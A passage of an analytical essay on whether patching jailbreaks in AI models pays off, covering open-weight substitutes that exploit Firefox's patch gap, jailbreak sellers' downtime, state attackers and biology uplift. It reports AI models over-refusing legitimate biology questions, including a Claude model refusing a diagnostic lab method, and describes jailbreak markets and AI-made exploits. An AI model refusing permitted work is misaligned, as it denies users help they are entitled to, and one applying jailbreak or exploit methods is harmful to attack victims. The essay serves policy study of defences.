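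Open-weight models have improved since then. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but not on a test of writing exploits (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners, but later published the weights.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Mozilla publishes some security fixes before users receive the update that contains them. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, a third of the median price of an exploit sold separately on RuMarket. Kit authors lacked new browser exploits like these in 2016. Because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, no AI provider can withdraw this ability, but Mozilla can shorten the time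 between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Once an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, more buyers can switch to it, and a patch to the closed model loses much of its value. At the current pace, a provider that adds safeguards to a new hacking ability may have about half a year before this happens. During that time, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix software flaws.

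The value of the delay also depends on how much damage the ability would do. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that an open-weight model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would have been a disaster. He thinks GLM-5.3 has reached that level, and he had seen little public evidence of change more than a month after its release. He largely kept to this view after a wave of serious flaws became public in October, but said he was nervous about it. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, because somebody still has to bring victims to the page.

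The evidence on biology is less direct. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 did slightly worse than three leading American models on hard olympiad questions from several sciences, scoring 74.5% against their 79% to 83%. Those questions don't measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

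The value of a patch depends heavily on how accurate the alternative models are. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses a 2025 experiment in which novices used AI in a laboratory. It reports that the models often gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 did better. An open-weight model that is a year behind may therefore answer a request but give advice that fails. In that case, a patch to a closed model would still be worth a lot, even if every buyer switched to the open-weight model.

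Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models by removing it from the training data. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that this worked on protein models without much damage to their other abilities. Someone who has the weights may be able to undo the protection with further training, so filtering might only delay an open-weight substitute.

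### Do fixes fail because jailbreaks return?

Patching a better-protected model is useful even if somebody always finds another jailbreak, because the jailbreak service doesn't work in the meantime. The common objection that patching is futile does hold for individual prompts used on weakly protected models.

If each jailbreak lasts *L* days and each replacement takes *D* days, the service works for this share of the time:

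*L* / (*L* + *D*)

| Jailbreak lasts | Replacement takes | Service works |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6 hours | 92% of the time |
| 30 days | 10 days | 75% of the time |
| 3 days | 10 days | 23% of the time |

A provider that fixes jailbreaks within three days achieves very little if sellers need only six hours to replace them. If replacements take ten days, the sellers' service is down most of the time, even though every jailbreak is eventually replaced. A seller who keeps spare jailbreaks can reduce *D* to almost zero. This is another reason to block whole classes of jailbreaks, since one defence may then disable the spares too.

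Exploit kit authors likewise coped with years of patches until replacements became scarce in 2016.

Downtime does little to reduce crime if most buyers switch. In the last row of the table, the service is down 77% of the time, which prevents 54% of the harm at *s* = 0.3 but only 8% at *s* = 0.9.

### Attackers who never buy a jailbreak

Another objection is that we can learn little from markets about the most dangerous attackers. A government agency or a skilled terrorist group would not need to buy from Kriminal. It would search for a jailbreak whenever success was worth more to it than *c*, regardless of what subscriptions might bring in. A state could easily afford a $14,000 cost that would bankrupt a small seller.

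The formula for harm prevented still applies to such attackers, but *h* becomes the daily chance of an attack multiplied by the damage. With invented numbers, a one in 10,000 chance each day of $1 billion in damage comes to $100,000 a day, about 2,000 times Kriminal's estimated income. A jailbreak can therefore be dangerous even if hardly anybody would pay for it, and market data cannot be used to estimate the chance of an attack or the damage.

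Patches may also do less to stop experts than novices. SecureBio had three experienced biologists question two early versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. The models usually withheld practical details but still discussed concepts and research directions. SecureBio concluded that withholding those details probably limited how much the models could help novices, but that experienced people might still get useful help. It did not make a serious attempt to jailbreak the models, so a determined expert might have got more.

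Skilled attackers can also avoid closed models. Axios reports that researchers at the company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. A patch to Claude or ChatGPT would not have stopped an agent that ran on a different model.

Low prices and poor products on forums are therefore evidence about ordinary criminals, but they do not show that a state or a terrorist group would find jailbreaks useless. A provider worried about those attackers cannot rely only on making jailbreaks unprofitable. It also has to watch for suspicious use and limit who can use its most dangerous models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

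### Legitimate users whom a patch refuses

A patch can also block legitimate users. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about a laboratory method that helps doctors detect infections by removing human DNA from samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. The comparison used only one question and one judge, but in this case the refusal sent a legitimate user to a substitute that was at least as good.

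Security workers also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Wrong refusals can outlast a patch's benefits. If *w* is their daily cost and the patch stays in place for *T* days, its net value is:

*h* × *D* × (1 − *s*) − *w* × *T*

Suppose a jailbreak does $5,000 of harm a day and the fix prevents seven days' harm, or $35,000. If the fix also wrongly refuses 1,000 requests a day, costing $1 each, the losses exceed the benefit after 35 days. At *s* = 0.9, they exceed it after five days. All these amounts are guesses, but the provider could count the wrong refusals directly.

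Removing the patch as soon as sellers have a replacement jailbreak is risky, because they could return to the old one whenever the provider fixed the new one. But if the provider keeps old patches while adding new narrow ones, wrong refusals could accumulate. A well-designed broad defence may avoid this, since Anthropic's newer classifiers refused far fewer requests than the original ones.

Providers can also change what a model refuses after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly tests models on the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous, some borderline and some harmless. SecureBio's experts thought everyone should be able to ask certain of these prompts. In early November 2026, the share of those that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, which still left more than four in ten unanswered.
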